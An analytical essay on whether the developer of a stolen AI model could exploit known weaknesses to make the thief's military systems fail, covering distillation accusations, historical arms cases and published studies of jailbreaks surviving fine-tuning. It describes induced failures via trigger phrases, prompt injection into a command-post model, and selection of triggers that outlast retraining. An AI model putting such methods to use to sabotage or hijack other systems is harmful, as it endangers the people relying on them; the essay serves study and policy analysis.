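# Whether the developer of a stolen AI model could make the thief's systems fail

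## What the question is and what has been stolen so far

An organisation that trains and tests an AI model learns a good deal about how the model goes wrong. If a foreign state steals the model and builds military or infrastructure systems on it, some of that knowledge may still apply to the stolen copy. The original developer, or its government, might then be able to deliberately make the thief's systems fail. Whether it could is mostly a technical question about machine learning, but how the thief would react to that possibility is an older kind of question about threats. A state that expects sabotage might leave the model alone, or it might become more dangerous in a crisis.

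Suppose that an intelligence service copies a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, from the servers of the company that trained it. The service's army trains the copy further to sort a command post's incoming intelligence reports into urgent, routine and irrelevant. Some months before the theft, the company's testers had found and recorded that one peculiar phrase makes the model misread any document containing it, but the company never got round to fixing the flaw. If someone on the company's side can get the phrase into a report that warns the command post of an attack, the model may label the report irrelevant, so that no officer reads it. There is no public record of anyone sabotaging a stolen model in this way.

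The intelligence service took the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Whoever has them can run and alter the model without the developer. The army fine-tuned its copy, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. Distillation is a way to reproduce a model's abilities without its weights, by training a new model on the old model's answers.

The peculiar phrase is a trigger, the input that sets off a fault. Research constantly discusses two other kinds of hostile input, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model obeys it as if its user had written it. Strictly, the phrase in the example is neither, since it only has to cause a misreading. It exploits a known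 weakness, a way to make the model fail that the developer found but did not create. If the company had deliberately trained the misreading into the model, it would be a planted flaw, or backdoor. Either way, the result is an induced failure, a malfunction caused by an outsider, though it may look exactly like an accident to the officers in the command post.

### Three ways of holding someone else's model

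Once a model's weights have been stolen, its developer cannot see what the thief does with the copy, withdraw it or correct it. The developer still has the original, which is identical to the copy at the time of the theft, and can keep testing it indefinitely. Any advantage the developer has over the thief comes entirely from what it knows.

A developer stays in control while its model is being distilled, because every answer has to come from the developer's own service. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI saw spikes in attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning on 24 and 25 July 2026, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, were at the core of the campaign. It had shut the campaign down by 28 July, but gave no figure for how often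 the extraction had worked.

US security agencies want AI companies to do more than close accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to anyone they suspect of distilling, so that the copier gets less out of them. This would deliberately damage someone else's model, and it is about as close to sabotage as published US policy comes. But a developer can do this only during the copying, because it can't change answers it has already sent. The copier's model also has its own weights, which the developer can examine only if the copier publishes them. Whether such a model inherits the weaknesses of the one it learned from is an empirical question.

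A developer's power over a licensed customer depends largely on where the model runs. If the customer reaches it through the developer's servers, the developer can update the model, log its use and refuse service. The US government worries about being exposed in this way itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the military and the intelligence agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The same concern came up in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A supplier's power to interfere comes from continuing access, which a thief cuts off by running the weights on its own machines.

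Some makers publish their weights for anyone to download. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, which covers a seven-month congressional investigation, reports that Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a base model from Moonshot. After an open release, the maker has no more technical control than the victim of a theft, though it chose which version to release and had time to prepare it. Its private knowledge of the model is probably less useful, because anyone can search the same weights for faults. The House Homeland Security Committee's report on the investigation (2026) found that much of the American use of Chinese open models is hard to track, and warned that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Makers can also stop publishing weights. Ding and Anderson,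 in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without them.

### Weights: no confirmed theft by a state

By December 2026, no government or company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. Few thefts of weights by anyone are known, according to Alper's Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The report covers letters in which Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights. The fact that a congressman in his position had to ask suggests that no full count is public, and perhaps that none exists outside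 the companies.

The laboratories' security has failed in smaller ways. Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a Vox article, describes a recording device that sat in an OpenAI meeting room for days before anyone found it, and a group of former US government staff who got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages in under twelve hours. OpenAI said it had no sign so far that the engineer under suspicion had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. A former OpenAI researcher told Vox that staff conversations can reveal how a company trains its models even when the intruder never gets the weights. A spy who reads the testers' messages may also learn about the peculiar phrase.

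NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, is "90% sure" that Chinese spies are already inside both companies. This is one insider's estimate, and no public proof supports it. But the absence of a confirmed theft is not strong evidence that none has happened, because a careful thief leaves little trace and has no reason to announce the theft, and a company that discovered one might have its own reasons for keeping quiet.

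The United States could also be the thief. In September 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce protested against remarks by Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA. According to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), Ellis had called Chinese firms in artificial intelligence, semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets for espionage. An American agency that built something on a stolen Chinese model would have the same reasons to wonder what the model's developers knew.

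### Distillation: many accusations and a denial

The public accusations concern the outputs of models. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum that accused entities "principally based in China" of distilling US frontier models on an industrial scale. ANI's *US flags industrial-scale AI model distillation by Chinese firms* quotes it at length. Kratsios wrote that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and used jailbreaks to extract proprietary information. He promised that the government would share what it knew with US companies, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable. He also conceded, as quoted in Asia Times, that models made in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the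 original".

That spring, it was still unclear how much any Chinese laboratory owed to distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an analysis sympathetic to the memo, acknowledged that the public record did not show this and that the debate had rested on disclosures by the targeted companies. The deterrents it discusses are conventional: a public list of offenders, export controls and sanctions.

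Reuters reported in July 2026 that researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had used outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own. The report was based on a review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and drew partly on research by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. Its researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a domestic model on the summaries, to run entirely within military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that classifies text on social media.

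Other examples in the review are weaker evidence than they first appear. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video with their communications cut, and the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model in simulated operations at sea. Reuters names no American model as the source in either case, and developers also commonly use distillation to shrink their own models. All of the examples are research, which does not show that the models are used in command posts. The two American models that Reuters identifies by version were also old and weak by the standards of 2026.

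In their advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI make a much larger claim. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text in which models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say distillation is the core of how these companies develop models, and that MiniMax even tried prompt injections to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 was out by early that year. The agencies may have had later versions of the DeepSeek models in mind, but either the dates or the list must be imprecise.

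China rejects the whole account. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as common practice among AI companies, including American ones, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The state-run Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory offered no evidence. Moonshot had already denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. If distillation is common practice, that is some reason not to call it "malicious", but it does not answer the charge that the companies used proxy accounts to evade access restrictions.

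If China has taken only outputs, the command-post case remains hypothetical in that the PLA would be running models that no American company had trained. An American company can download and test any weights that a Chinese developer publishes, but so can everyone else, and the company would still lack any version that the PLA had trained further for its own use.

### The argument in five premises

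The claim that a developer could turn its knowledge against a thief, and so influence what the thief does, needs all of the following to be true:

1. The developer knows of weaknesses in the model that the thief does not know.
2. Those weaknesses survive the changes that the thief makes to the model.
3. A trigger can reach the model inside the thief's system.
4. The failure that results serves the developer's side.
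5. The prospect of such a failure changes the thief's conduct in a predictable direction.

Each of these can fail in the command post. The army has the weights and can run its own tests, so it may find the phrase. Fine-tuning on thousands of real reports may make the phrase harmless, and the company has no copy of the altered model to test. The phrase also needs a delivery path, a route by which an outsider's input reaches the model. A military network may offer few, although a system that reads reports about an enemy will sometimes read what the enemy wrote. The direction of the error also matters, because a misreading that hides a true warning helps the other side, but one that turns a routine report into news of an incoming attack could get that side's soldiers killed.

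The probabilities of the premises also have to be multiplied together. If each of the first four had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the attack would have a 24% chance of success. These figures are only illustrative, and they may understate the developer's chances, because its records may contain hundreds of weaknesses and it needs only one. If 100 weaknesses each had an independent 3% chance of surviving the thief's retraining, the chance that at least one survived would be about 95%. But the weaknesses are unlikely to be independent, because retraining that fixes one will probably fix others like it. The developer also would not know which weakness had survived.

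Unlike the others, the fifth premise concerns what the thief believes. Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain, and a thief's expectations can be wrong. A government that feared a hidden weakness might hold back from using a stolen model even if no usable weakness existed. A government that had never heard of the danger would go ahead, however good the developer's trigger was. Fear could also lead the thief to do things the developer's side would not want. The thief might steal the model anyway and test it harder, or, in a confrontation, act early while it still trusted its systems. Strategists use the term "crisis instability" for a situation in which each side has reason to strike or escalate early.

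## What the original developer knows that the thief does not

On the day of a theft, the developer of a frontier model will almost certainly know of weaknesses in it that the thief does not. Its testers have attacked the model, and if the model is already on sale, customers have run into faults that the testers missed. But this knowledge helps the developer only if some of those weaknesses would cause harm inside the thief's system, and much of what testers record would not.

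### Which weaknesses outlast the refusals

Jailbreaks get most of the public attention, but they would be the least useful against an army. Developers train their models to refuse help with weapons, among other things, and an army wants that help, so it would remove the refusals itself. A jailbreak would then only get the model to do what its operators could already get by asking. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, Banerjee gives this as one reason to steal a model, since the thief can fine-tune the safeguards away and keep a version that helps with anything.

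One exception is that the army may train its own restrictions into the copy, such as never passing on an order without an officer's approval. Jailbreak methods, such as asking the model to play a character who follows different rules, might work against those restrictions too. But these methods mostly require a conversation with the model, and only the army's own staff can talk to a model in a command post.

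Models also refuse harmless requests that look like harmful ones. If the stolen copy still did this, an outsider could make it refuse to process a report by adding a passage that looked harmful. Training that removes refusals should remove these too, though perhaps not all of them. The army would probably stop the training once the model answered the army's own questions, and might never test it on a report that contained, say, a description of child abuse. If the model did refuse such a report, an officer would see that it had not been sorted and could read it.

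The model's tendency to obey injected text is harder to remove, because the army needs the model to follow instructions and the model is poor at telling whose instructions it is reading. An attacker who can exploit this can also choose how the model fails. For example, the hidden text might tell the model to label one particular report as routine and treat everything else normally.

Some inputs may make a model produce nonsense. One example is a string that is in the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of text fragments it can read, but hardly ever appeared in its training text, so training barely adjusted the numbers that represent it. Removing the model's refusals would not fix this. But anyone with the weights can look for numbers that training barely changed, and ordinary software can delete the corresponding strings from the input before the model reads it. The operators would also notice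 the nonsense at once.

The peculiar phrase in the command post triggers an error of judgement. A model might also treat anything laid out like an official bulletin as true, or underrate a warning that gives distances in an unfamiliar unit. Each answer reads sensibly, so only someone who already knows the truth can see that it is wrong. These errors are the best weaknesses for a saboteur because they look like accidents and have nothing to do with refusals.

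These may also be the errors that the developer knows least about. Companies test their models for the harms they fear and the uses they sell, and few will have spent much time checking how their models sort intelligence reports. A developer that wanted to find many of these errors would have to search for them based on a guess about what the thief was building.

### What the weights leave out

The weights show the thief how the model is put together, but Banerjee thinks they reveal "not much else". The model's weaknesses are in the weights, but the thief gets no list of them. The developer has several kinds of records that would help to compile one.

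The developer's red team, the staff and contractors whose job is to attack the model, keeps transcripts of the attacks that worked. Some of these exploit faults that the company judged too minor or too expensive to fix. The developer also has logs of what went wrong in use. A service with millions of users will encounter failures that no test team would have thought of, whereas an army running the model in private learns only from its own staff. The developer will have few such logs if the model is stolen before release, and Banerjee considers this one of the better reasons to steal a model that early.

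The developer also has the training data. If the model saw very few examples of something, or saw many with the wrong label, the developer can predict where it will go wrong and test the prediction. A thief has to work backwards. Banerjee says a thief could try model inversion, a family of techniques for recovering information about a model's training from the model itself, but he doesn't seem to expect much from it.

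The company also has checkpoints, copies of the model it saved during training. It can compare the copies from before and after a repair to see whether the repair removed a fault or only taught the model to pass the test for it. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, may explain why the peculiar phrase causes a misreading. A researcher who understood the cause could write other phrases with the same effect, which would help if the army had found and blocked the original. The army can do the same research on its own copy, but it starts later and without the people who trained the model.

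The developer's most useful record may be its list of repairs made after the theft. Every fault that the company later finds in the stolen version and fixes for its customers is still in the thief's copy, unless the thief finds and fixes it too. The thief can get a hint by sending the same inputs to its own copy and to the developer's current service and comparing the answers. But very few of the thousands of differences between an old version and a new one are repairs.

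All this assumes that somebody keeps working on the old model. A company has little commercial reason to test a version it has replaced, and its best testers will have moved on to the next one. If a government wanted the advantage to last, it would probably have to pay for the testing.

### How many faults testing turns up

Public test results show that faults are plentiful and easy to find, though they mostly concern refusals. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, tested eight models with published weights, including models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI. Each model received 1,024 standalone hostile messages, of which 13.11% succeeded on average, or about 134 per model. The rate ranged from 6.35% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b to 21.97% for Mistral's Large-2. When the attack could continue over several messages, the average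 rose to 64.21%, and attacks on Mistral's model succeeded 92.78% of the time.

These figures should be discounted somewhat. Cisco sells the testing product that the team used. Another language model judged whether each attack had worked, and the team warns of false positives and negatives. None of the eight models was the most capable of its day. More importantly for the command post, an attack counted as successful if the model broke its own safety rules, for example by producing harmful content or revealing its hidden instructions. An attack that only made the model misread a warning would not have counted. Most of the 134 successes would therefore be useless against a thief that had removed the model's refusals. The high success rates for longer attacks matter even less, because an outsider can perhaps get one document in front of the army's model but can hardly hold a conversation with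 it.

How much testers find depends on how hard they try. Chang and colleagues cite work by Milad Nasr and others on 12 defences against such attacks. Attacks fixed in advance often had a success rate near zero, while attackers who adapted to the defence beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Neither a company nor a thief should assume that few weaknesses remain after fixing what a standard set of tests found.

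Developers publish much less than they find, and a lot of what they publish consists of rates. OpenAI's model card for GPT-OSS-20b, the document that describes the model and its tests, gives refusal rates of 0.960 to 0.982 in its jailbreak evaluation, according to Chang and colleagues. This tells a thief that about 2% to 4% of the attacks got through, but not which ones.

Not every developer would have a large private record to draw on. Chang and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely, while the technical reports of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not mention safety or security. Companies may test more than they report, but if an American agency stole a Chinese model, the developer might have less to use against the agency.

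### What the thief can find for itself

An obvious objection to the premise that the developer knows more is that the thief has the same weights. Most attackers can only use a model through the developer's service, so they have to try inputs and watch what happens. The thief can use the weights to calculate how each small change to an input would shift the model's answer, and use those calculations to search for inputs that make it fail. The Cisco team treated the models as black boxes and used an attacker model to carry out the tests, so its results are probably nearer the lower end of what a well-funded thief could find. The thief can also have the stolen model write tests against itself, and will need fewer people to run the search as models improve.

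The thief also knows what it is building, so unlike the developer, it can test the model on thousands of old intelligence reports for which it knows the right answers. These tests should expose the errors that turn up in ordinary work, but they are much less likely to expose the peculiar phrase, which appears in a report only when somebody puts it there.

The developer's lead depends on how many of its recorded weaknesses the thief also finds. If each side has found 100 usable weaknesses independently and ten are the same, the developer still has 90 to itself. With 90 in common, it has only ten. The overlap can also be used to estimate the total number of weaknesses in the model, as biologists do for fish in a lake. The estimate is about 1,000 in the first case (100 × 100 ÷ 10) and about 111 in the second. This assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In reality some are easier,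 and both sides will tend to find those, so the ones that only the developer knows will mostly be obscure. The developer can't make this estimate in practice, because it never sees the thief's list.

The developer may not be able to keep its own list of triggers secret either. Banerjee suspects that anyone capable of stealing a model's weights has probably taken many of the company's other secrets as well. If anything, the testers' records are easier to steal, because a frontier model's weights make a very large file, which a company can watch for as it leaves the network, whereas a list of triggers would fit in an email attachment. The former government staff who got into Anthropic's Slack messages had access to the sort of place where testers discuss their results. A developer that wanted to use its knowledge would do better to rely on what it found after the theft, and to keep that on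 machines that few people could access.

These objections weaken the premise but don't defeat it, because the thief has to find every serious weakness or change the model so much that the developer can no longer exploit the rest.

### The same fault in the developer's own products

A weakness in the stolen copy is usually also a weakness in the original. If the peculiar phrase makes the army's copy misread a report, it will probably do the same to the version the company sells to banks, hospitals and its own country's armed forces. A thief that finds the phrase can use it against all of them. It can also search for more such phrases unnoticed, because its attempts run on its own machines and never appear in the company's logs.

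An intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in a popular operating system has to choose between exploiting it and having it repaired, since the repair reaches friends and enemies alike. The developer of a stolen AI model can avoid this choice more easily than a software company could, because a repair to the model goes only to the developer's customers. If the model misreads a certain phrase, the developer could fix the misreading in its own copy, say nothing about it, and keep the phrase for use against the stolen one.

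That works only for faults that the company can fix. Retraining may fix the misreading of one phrase but not of close variants, and obedience to injected text has been much harder to fix. Some weaknesses also seem common to language models in general. Chang and colleagues tested eight models from eight different companies, and the same families of attack worked to some degree on all of them. Knowing about such a weakness gives the developer no advantage, because everyone already knows about it and the developer's own systems are as exposed as the thief's.

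The trigger also stops being secret once someone uses it. The thief can find it in its system's input logs, block it, and then try it on the developer's customers. Any customer still running the unrepaired version would be vulnerable to an attack the developer created.

### The Exocet in 1982

Arms manufacturers have been in a similar position when their government sided against a buyer in a war. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in April 1982. In May it used Exocet anti-ship missiles it had bought from France to hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield and the supply ship Atlantic Conveyor, killing 32 people. According to MercoPress' *BBC documents reveal French double role during the Falklands conflict* (2012), President François Mitterrand embargoed arms sales to Argentina and gave London detailed information about the aircraft and weapons that Argentina had bought from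 France.

Some of what the French passed on is now public. In a declassified signal listed in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* papers, the British defence attaché in Paris reported the French view that Argentina could fit the Exocet to its French-built Super Étendard jets without help in about ten days. In another signal from the same archive, the Ministry of Defence asked whether the embargo would stop the French manufacturer from assisting with that work. Such information helps an opponent judge when a weapon will be ready, but it doesn't make the weapon fail.

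The British government behaved as if it had no way to make Argentina's Exocet missiles fail, and put its effort into stopping Argentina from getting more. ITV's *Falklands war files released* (2012) describes official papers showing that London intensely distrusted France over the possible supply of more Exocets, even though Margaret Thatcher publicly praised Mitterrand. In a message catalogued by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, she warned him that news of French Exocets going to Peru, which might pass them on to Argentina, would have "a devastating effect" on relations.

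The maker's knowledge also helped Argentina. A French technical team, mostly employees of a company controlled by the French state, stayed in the country throughout the war. Its leader, Hervé Colin, told a journalist in 1982 that three missile launchers had failed a test and that his team had found the problem. Argentina was then able to fire Exocets from all three. France's foreign intelligence service had an informer in the team, and a former senior official of the service told the BBC that the help bordered on treason. Even if a president decides to share a manufacturer's knowledge with one side, engineers who have that knowledge may be working for the other. The thief of an AI model has no service contract with the developer, but it can try to recruit the developer's former employees.

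The "kill switch", by contrast, remains a rumour. In May 2022, 40 years after the attack on HMS Sheffield, senior British MPs demanded an inquiry into whether France had been dishonest about a device that could have disabled the missiles (MercoPress, 2022). The Week's *France and the Falklands War missile* traces the allegation to the Daily Mail and notes that Mitterrand had denied that any such feature existed. The demand for an inquiry shows only that the MPs were suspicious. Britain's alarm in 1982 doesn't settle the question either, because the allegation is that France kept the device secret from London. Even if the rumour were true, the device would be an example of a planted flaw, and would tell us little about the faults that a developer merely happens to know.

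### Iraq's air defences in 1991

A similar story is told about the Gulf War, in which a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The French company Thomson-CSF had built KARI, the computer network that linked Iraq's radars, missiles and interceptor aircraft. People often say that France, a member of the coalition, handed over the design, but the public evidence supports only a reported American request for details of a different system. In September 1990 the Los Angeles Times (1990) relayed a Financial Times report that American officials had asked the French Defence Ministry for technical details of Thomson equipment in Iraq for jamming the communications of American airborne radar planes. Thomson denied having supplied anything that could do so, and the article does not give the ministry's answer.

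KARI had a serious known weakness. Singh's *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* explains that it could manage only 20 to 40 hostile aircraft at once and was designed to meet attacks from Iran in the east and Israel in the west. The coalition attacked with far more aircraft, mainly from the south. In December 1990 a US Navy intelligence unit predicted that the Iraqi command would not function well under a concerted air campaign. It is unclear whether the prediction drew on any information from France. Iraq presumably also knew the network's limits, but it could not replace the network in the five months between the invasion of Kuwait and the first air raids.

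CRRC's *A 1991 Dossier on the Role of the Iraqi Air Force* (1991), a top-secret study from an archive of captured Iraqi documents, gives the air force's own account of how the coalition got a complete picture of its defences. The account describes satellites, reconnaissance aircraft and drones, but doesn't mention the French manufacturer. The air force's officers had good reason to blame French treachery, which would have excused their defeat, and they list France among the powers that had helped Washington at the United Nations. They also kept relying on French equipment. They placed Roland missiles, a joint French and German product, around headquarters and other vital sites, and adapted ten Soviet-built MiG-29 fighters to carry French jamming pods. An internal study can be wrong or self-serving, and some of this one's claims for the air force are generous. But the omission suggests that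 Iraq did not see the maker's knowledge as decisive.

The officers describe something like an induced failure. Coalition aircraft released decoys that looked like attacking planes on Iraqi radar, to make the defenders waste missiles and shells, and the crews fired at them. Once Iraqi commanders understood the trick, they told crews to hold their fire and watch whether a target slowed down, which only a decoy would do. The coalition didn't need secrets from Thomson-CSF for this, because any defence that relies on radar can be fooled by false echoes.

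Parts of Iraq's defences also kept working when the network failed. According to Singh, only three of 16 interception centres were fully operational after two weeks of bombing, but local networks carried on with telephone lines and human observers. CRRC's dossier attributes this to plans the air force had made and rehearsed for losing communications. An army that kept enough officers to sort reports by hand could survive the failure of its model in the same way, though it would work more slowly.

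### Belenko and the MiG-25

On 6 September 1976 Lieutenant Viktor Belenko of the Soviet Air Defence Forces flew his MiG-25 to Hakodate in northern Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. Facts on File's *MiG-25 Pilot Defects* (1976) called the aircraft one of the Soviet Union's newest and most secret. Belenko also brought a notebook of flight data, according to the CIA's *Former Soviet Pilot Viktor Belenko's Military Identity Document*, and he spent months answering questions. The Americans had the aircraft, some of its paperwork and a pilot who knew how to fly it. A thief that took a model's weights, the testers' records and one of the testers would be in roughly the same position.

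American experts had time to study the aircraft's design and systems thoroughly before Japan sent it back in pieces, according to testpilot.ru's *MiG-25PD (product 84D) «FoxBat-E»*. On the fourth day, without waiting to find out what they had learned, the Soviet Council of Ministers ordered urgent work on the aircraft's weapons and electronics. The resulting MiG-25PD had a new radar, the Saphir-25, in place of the Smerch-A that Belenko had exposed, and could carry an additional type of missile, according to The National Interest's *Russian Pilot Defected with MiG-25 Foxbat Fighter Jet*.

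A developer whose weights have been stolen is in the same position as the Soviet Union when it learned, after a pilot landed in Japan, that its radar was compromised. An adversary is taking its product apart, so it has to change the versions that it and its customers still use. But the thief has the same reason to make changes, because it knows from the start that the people who trained the model have studied it for longer. It can also begin retraining the model as soon as it has the weights, whereas the Soviet Union had to design a new radar and fit it to its aircraft.

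## Whether known weaknesses survive the thief's retraining

A thief will almost certainly retrain a stolen model, if only to teach it a new job. In tests on small models, many jailbreaks that attackers found using only the original model still worked after ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers call this transfer. There seems to be no published test of whether an error like the command post's misreading also transfers, and no test of either kind on a model near the frontier. If a copier instead trains a new model on the original's answers, the new model probably keeps far fewer of the original's weaknesses.

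### Why fine-tuning leaves so much in place

Fine-tuning makes a small change to a very large model. The developer sets the model's numbers over a long training run on an enormous body of text, and the thief then adjusts them with perhaps a few thousand examples of the work it wants done. One common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original numbers unchanged and trains a separate add-on that can be less than a thousandth of the model's size.

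The army trains its copy to sort reports, using examples that officers have already labelled. None of these examples contains the peculiar phrase, so the training doesn't directly correct the misreading. The misreading can still disappear as a side effect, because each adjustment to the model changes its answers to many inputs.

Let *s* be the margin by which the model prefers the wrong label to the right one, for a report *x* that contains the phrase. If *w* stands for the weights and Δ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them, then for small changes

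*s*(*x*; *w* + Δ) ≈ *s*(*x*; *w*) + ∇*s*(*x*; *w*) · Δ

where ∇*s* is the rate at which the margin changes as each weight changes. The last term is the shift in the margin. It is small if Δ is small, or if the training mostly changed numbers that have little influence on this particular report. The misreading survives as long as the margin stays above zero. So a phrase that misleads the model by a wide margin should outlast a good deal of retraining, while one that only just works may fail after a little. The approximation gets worse as the retraining gets heavier, so how much survives in practice is a matter for experiment.

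### How often jailbreaks carry over

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker in much the same position as the developer of a stolen model. The attacker has a base model and can examine it freely. They know that somebody else made the target by fine-tuning that model, but they can't see the target's weights, training data or answers.

The team took eight base models from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Baichuan, each with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It fine-tuned each model on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. It then prepared jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests and tried them on the fine-tuned versions. A jailbreak counted as a success only if it worked on both the base model and the fine-tuned version. Another language model judged the answers. Two people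 checked 50 of the successes against one fine-tuned version and rated 37 as specific and harmful, and 13 as vague or incomplete.

Jailbreaks found with a standard attack method, which isn't designed to find ones that last, transferred in 9.4% to 39.6% of cases, depending on the base model. Tan and colleagues' own method is designed to find jailbreaks that are likely to survive fine-tuning, and these transferred in 62.6% to 89.0% of cases. Both ranges understate how many jailbreaks survive, because some never worked on the base model. The table gives the success rates the team reports before and after fine-tuning, in per cent, with the figures after fine-tuning averaged over the five versions.

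| Base model | Standard method, base | Standard method, fine-tuned | Team's method, base | Team's method, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45 | 24.4 | 87 | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24 | 9.4 | 82 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34 | 12.4 | 96 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43 | 17.2 | 100 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 48 | 17.8 | 92 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54 | 30.0 | 100 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 64 | 24.4 | 100 | 67.2 |
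| Baichuan 2 7B | 72 | 39.6 | 99 | 85.6 |

Dividing the later figure by the earlier one gives a survival rate of about 36% to 56% for the standard method and 67% to 89% for the team's. These rates are rough because the two figures may not come from exactly the same prompts. The attacks in a red team's old records are probably more like the standard method's, since nobody chose them for how well they survive retraining. But even 36% is far above the 3% survival rate that made it likely that at least one weakness survived in the illustration with 100 independent weaknesses.

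Knowing the base model made a large difference. Three methods that didn't use this knowledge succeeded at most 25.4% of the time against any family of targets, and usually much less often. A fourth reached 40.2% against versions of Llama 2 7B, but it had used Llama 2 7B itself to prepare the attacks. Against the other seven families, it succeeded at most 21.8% of the time.

Tan and colleagues also altered the models in ways that a real user might. Quantisation, which stores the numbers less precisely so that the model needs fewer resources to run, left the success rate of their own method between 57% and 86%. With LoRA in place of full fine-tuning, the rate was 66% to 85%. A watermark, which slightly biases the model's choice of words so that others can recognise its output, made almost no difference. A further round of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards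 answers that people prefer, caused the largest drop, from an average of about 75% to 67%. The developer's knowledge would still be of some use after any of these changes.

A developer could make an informed guess about which triggers had survived. For Llama 2 7B, the team trained a simple classifier on the base model's internal activity, and it predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version it had not seen. This held even when only the unseen version had learned mathematics. The developer could also fine-tune copies of its own model and check which triggers still worked on them. It might not need to guess the thief's purpose accurately. The team's attack on a version trained for programming succeeded 76% of the time when none of the practice copies had learned programming, and 72% when one had.

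### Where transfer fails

The results are less encouraging for a developer when the retraining changes the part of the model that reads the trigger. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, answers questions about pictures. Its vision encoder turns a picture into numbers that its language model can process. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made pictures that jailbroke two sizes of this model, then tried them on versions they had fine-tuned on 3,927 examples of safe behaviour.

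Ordinary trigger pictures worked on the base models 80% to 99% of the time. They worked 24% to 71% of the time on versions that kept the original vision encoder, and never on versions with a retrained encoder. An army that used a stolen model to read drone footage would probably retrain the encoder, because most pictures in a general model's training look nothing like the ground from the air. This might make the developer's trigger pictures useless, even if the army didn't know they existed.

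The team's own pictures did much better, succeeding 87% to 97% of the time on versions with a retrained encoder. The team had selected them to keep working when the encoder's numbers changed a little. Without that selection, pictures made by the same method succeeded 1.92% of the time on the larger model after full fine-tuning. In terms of the formula, the selected pictures probably started with a wide margin.

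But the attacker in this experiment also wrote the question that went with the picture and told the model how to begin its answer. An attack counted as a success if the answer began that way and contained no refusal. The text alone worked only 2% to 6% of the time on the versions with retrained encoders, so the attack's success depended mostly on the picture. Still, someone who can only put an object in front of a drone's camera can't write the question. In a separate test without the added instruction, Wang and colleagues had the model continue passages that tend to provoke abuse. One automatic rating tool flagged 58% of the continuations as toxic in some way when the picture was used, compared with 15% without any attack.

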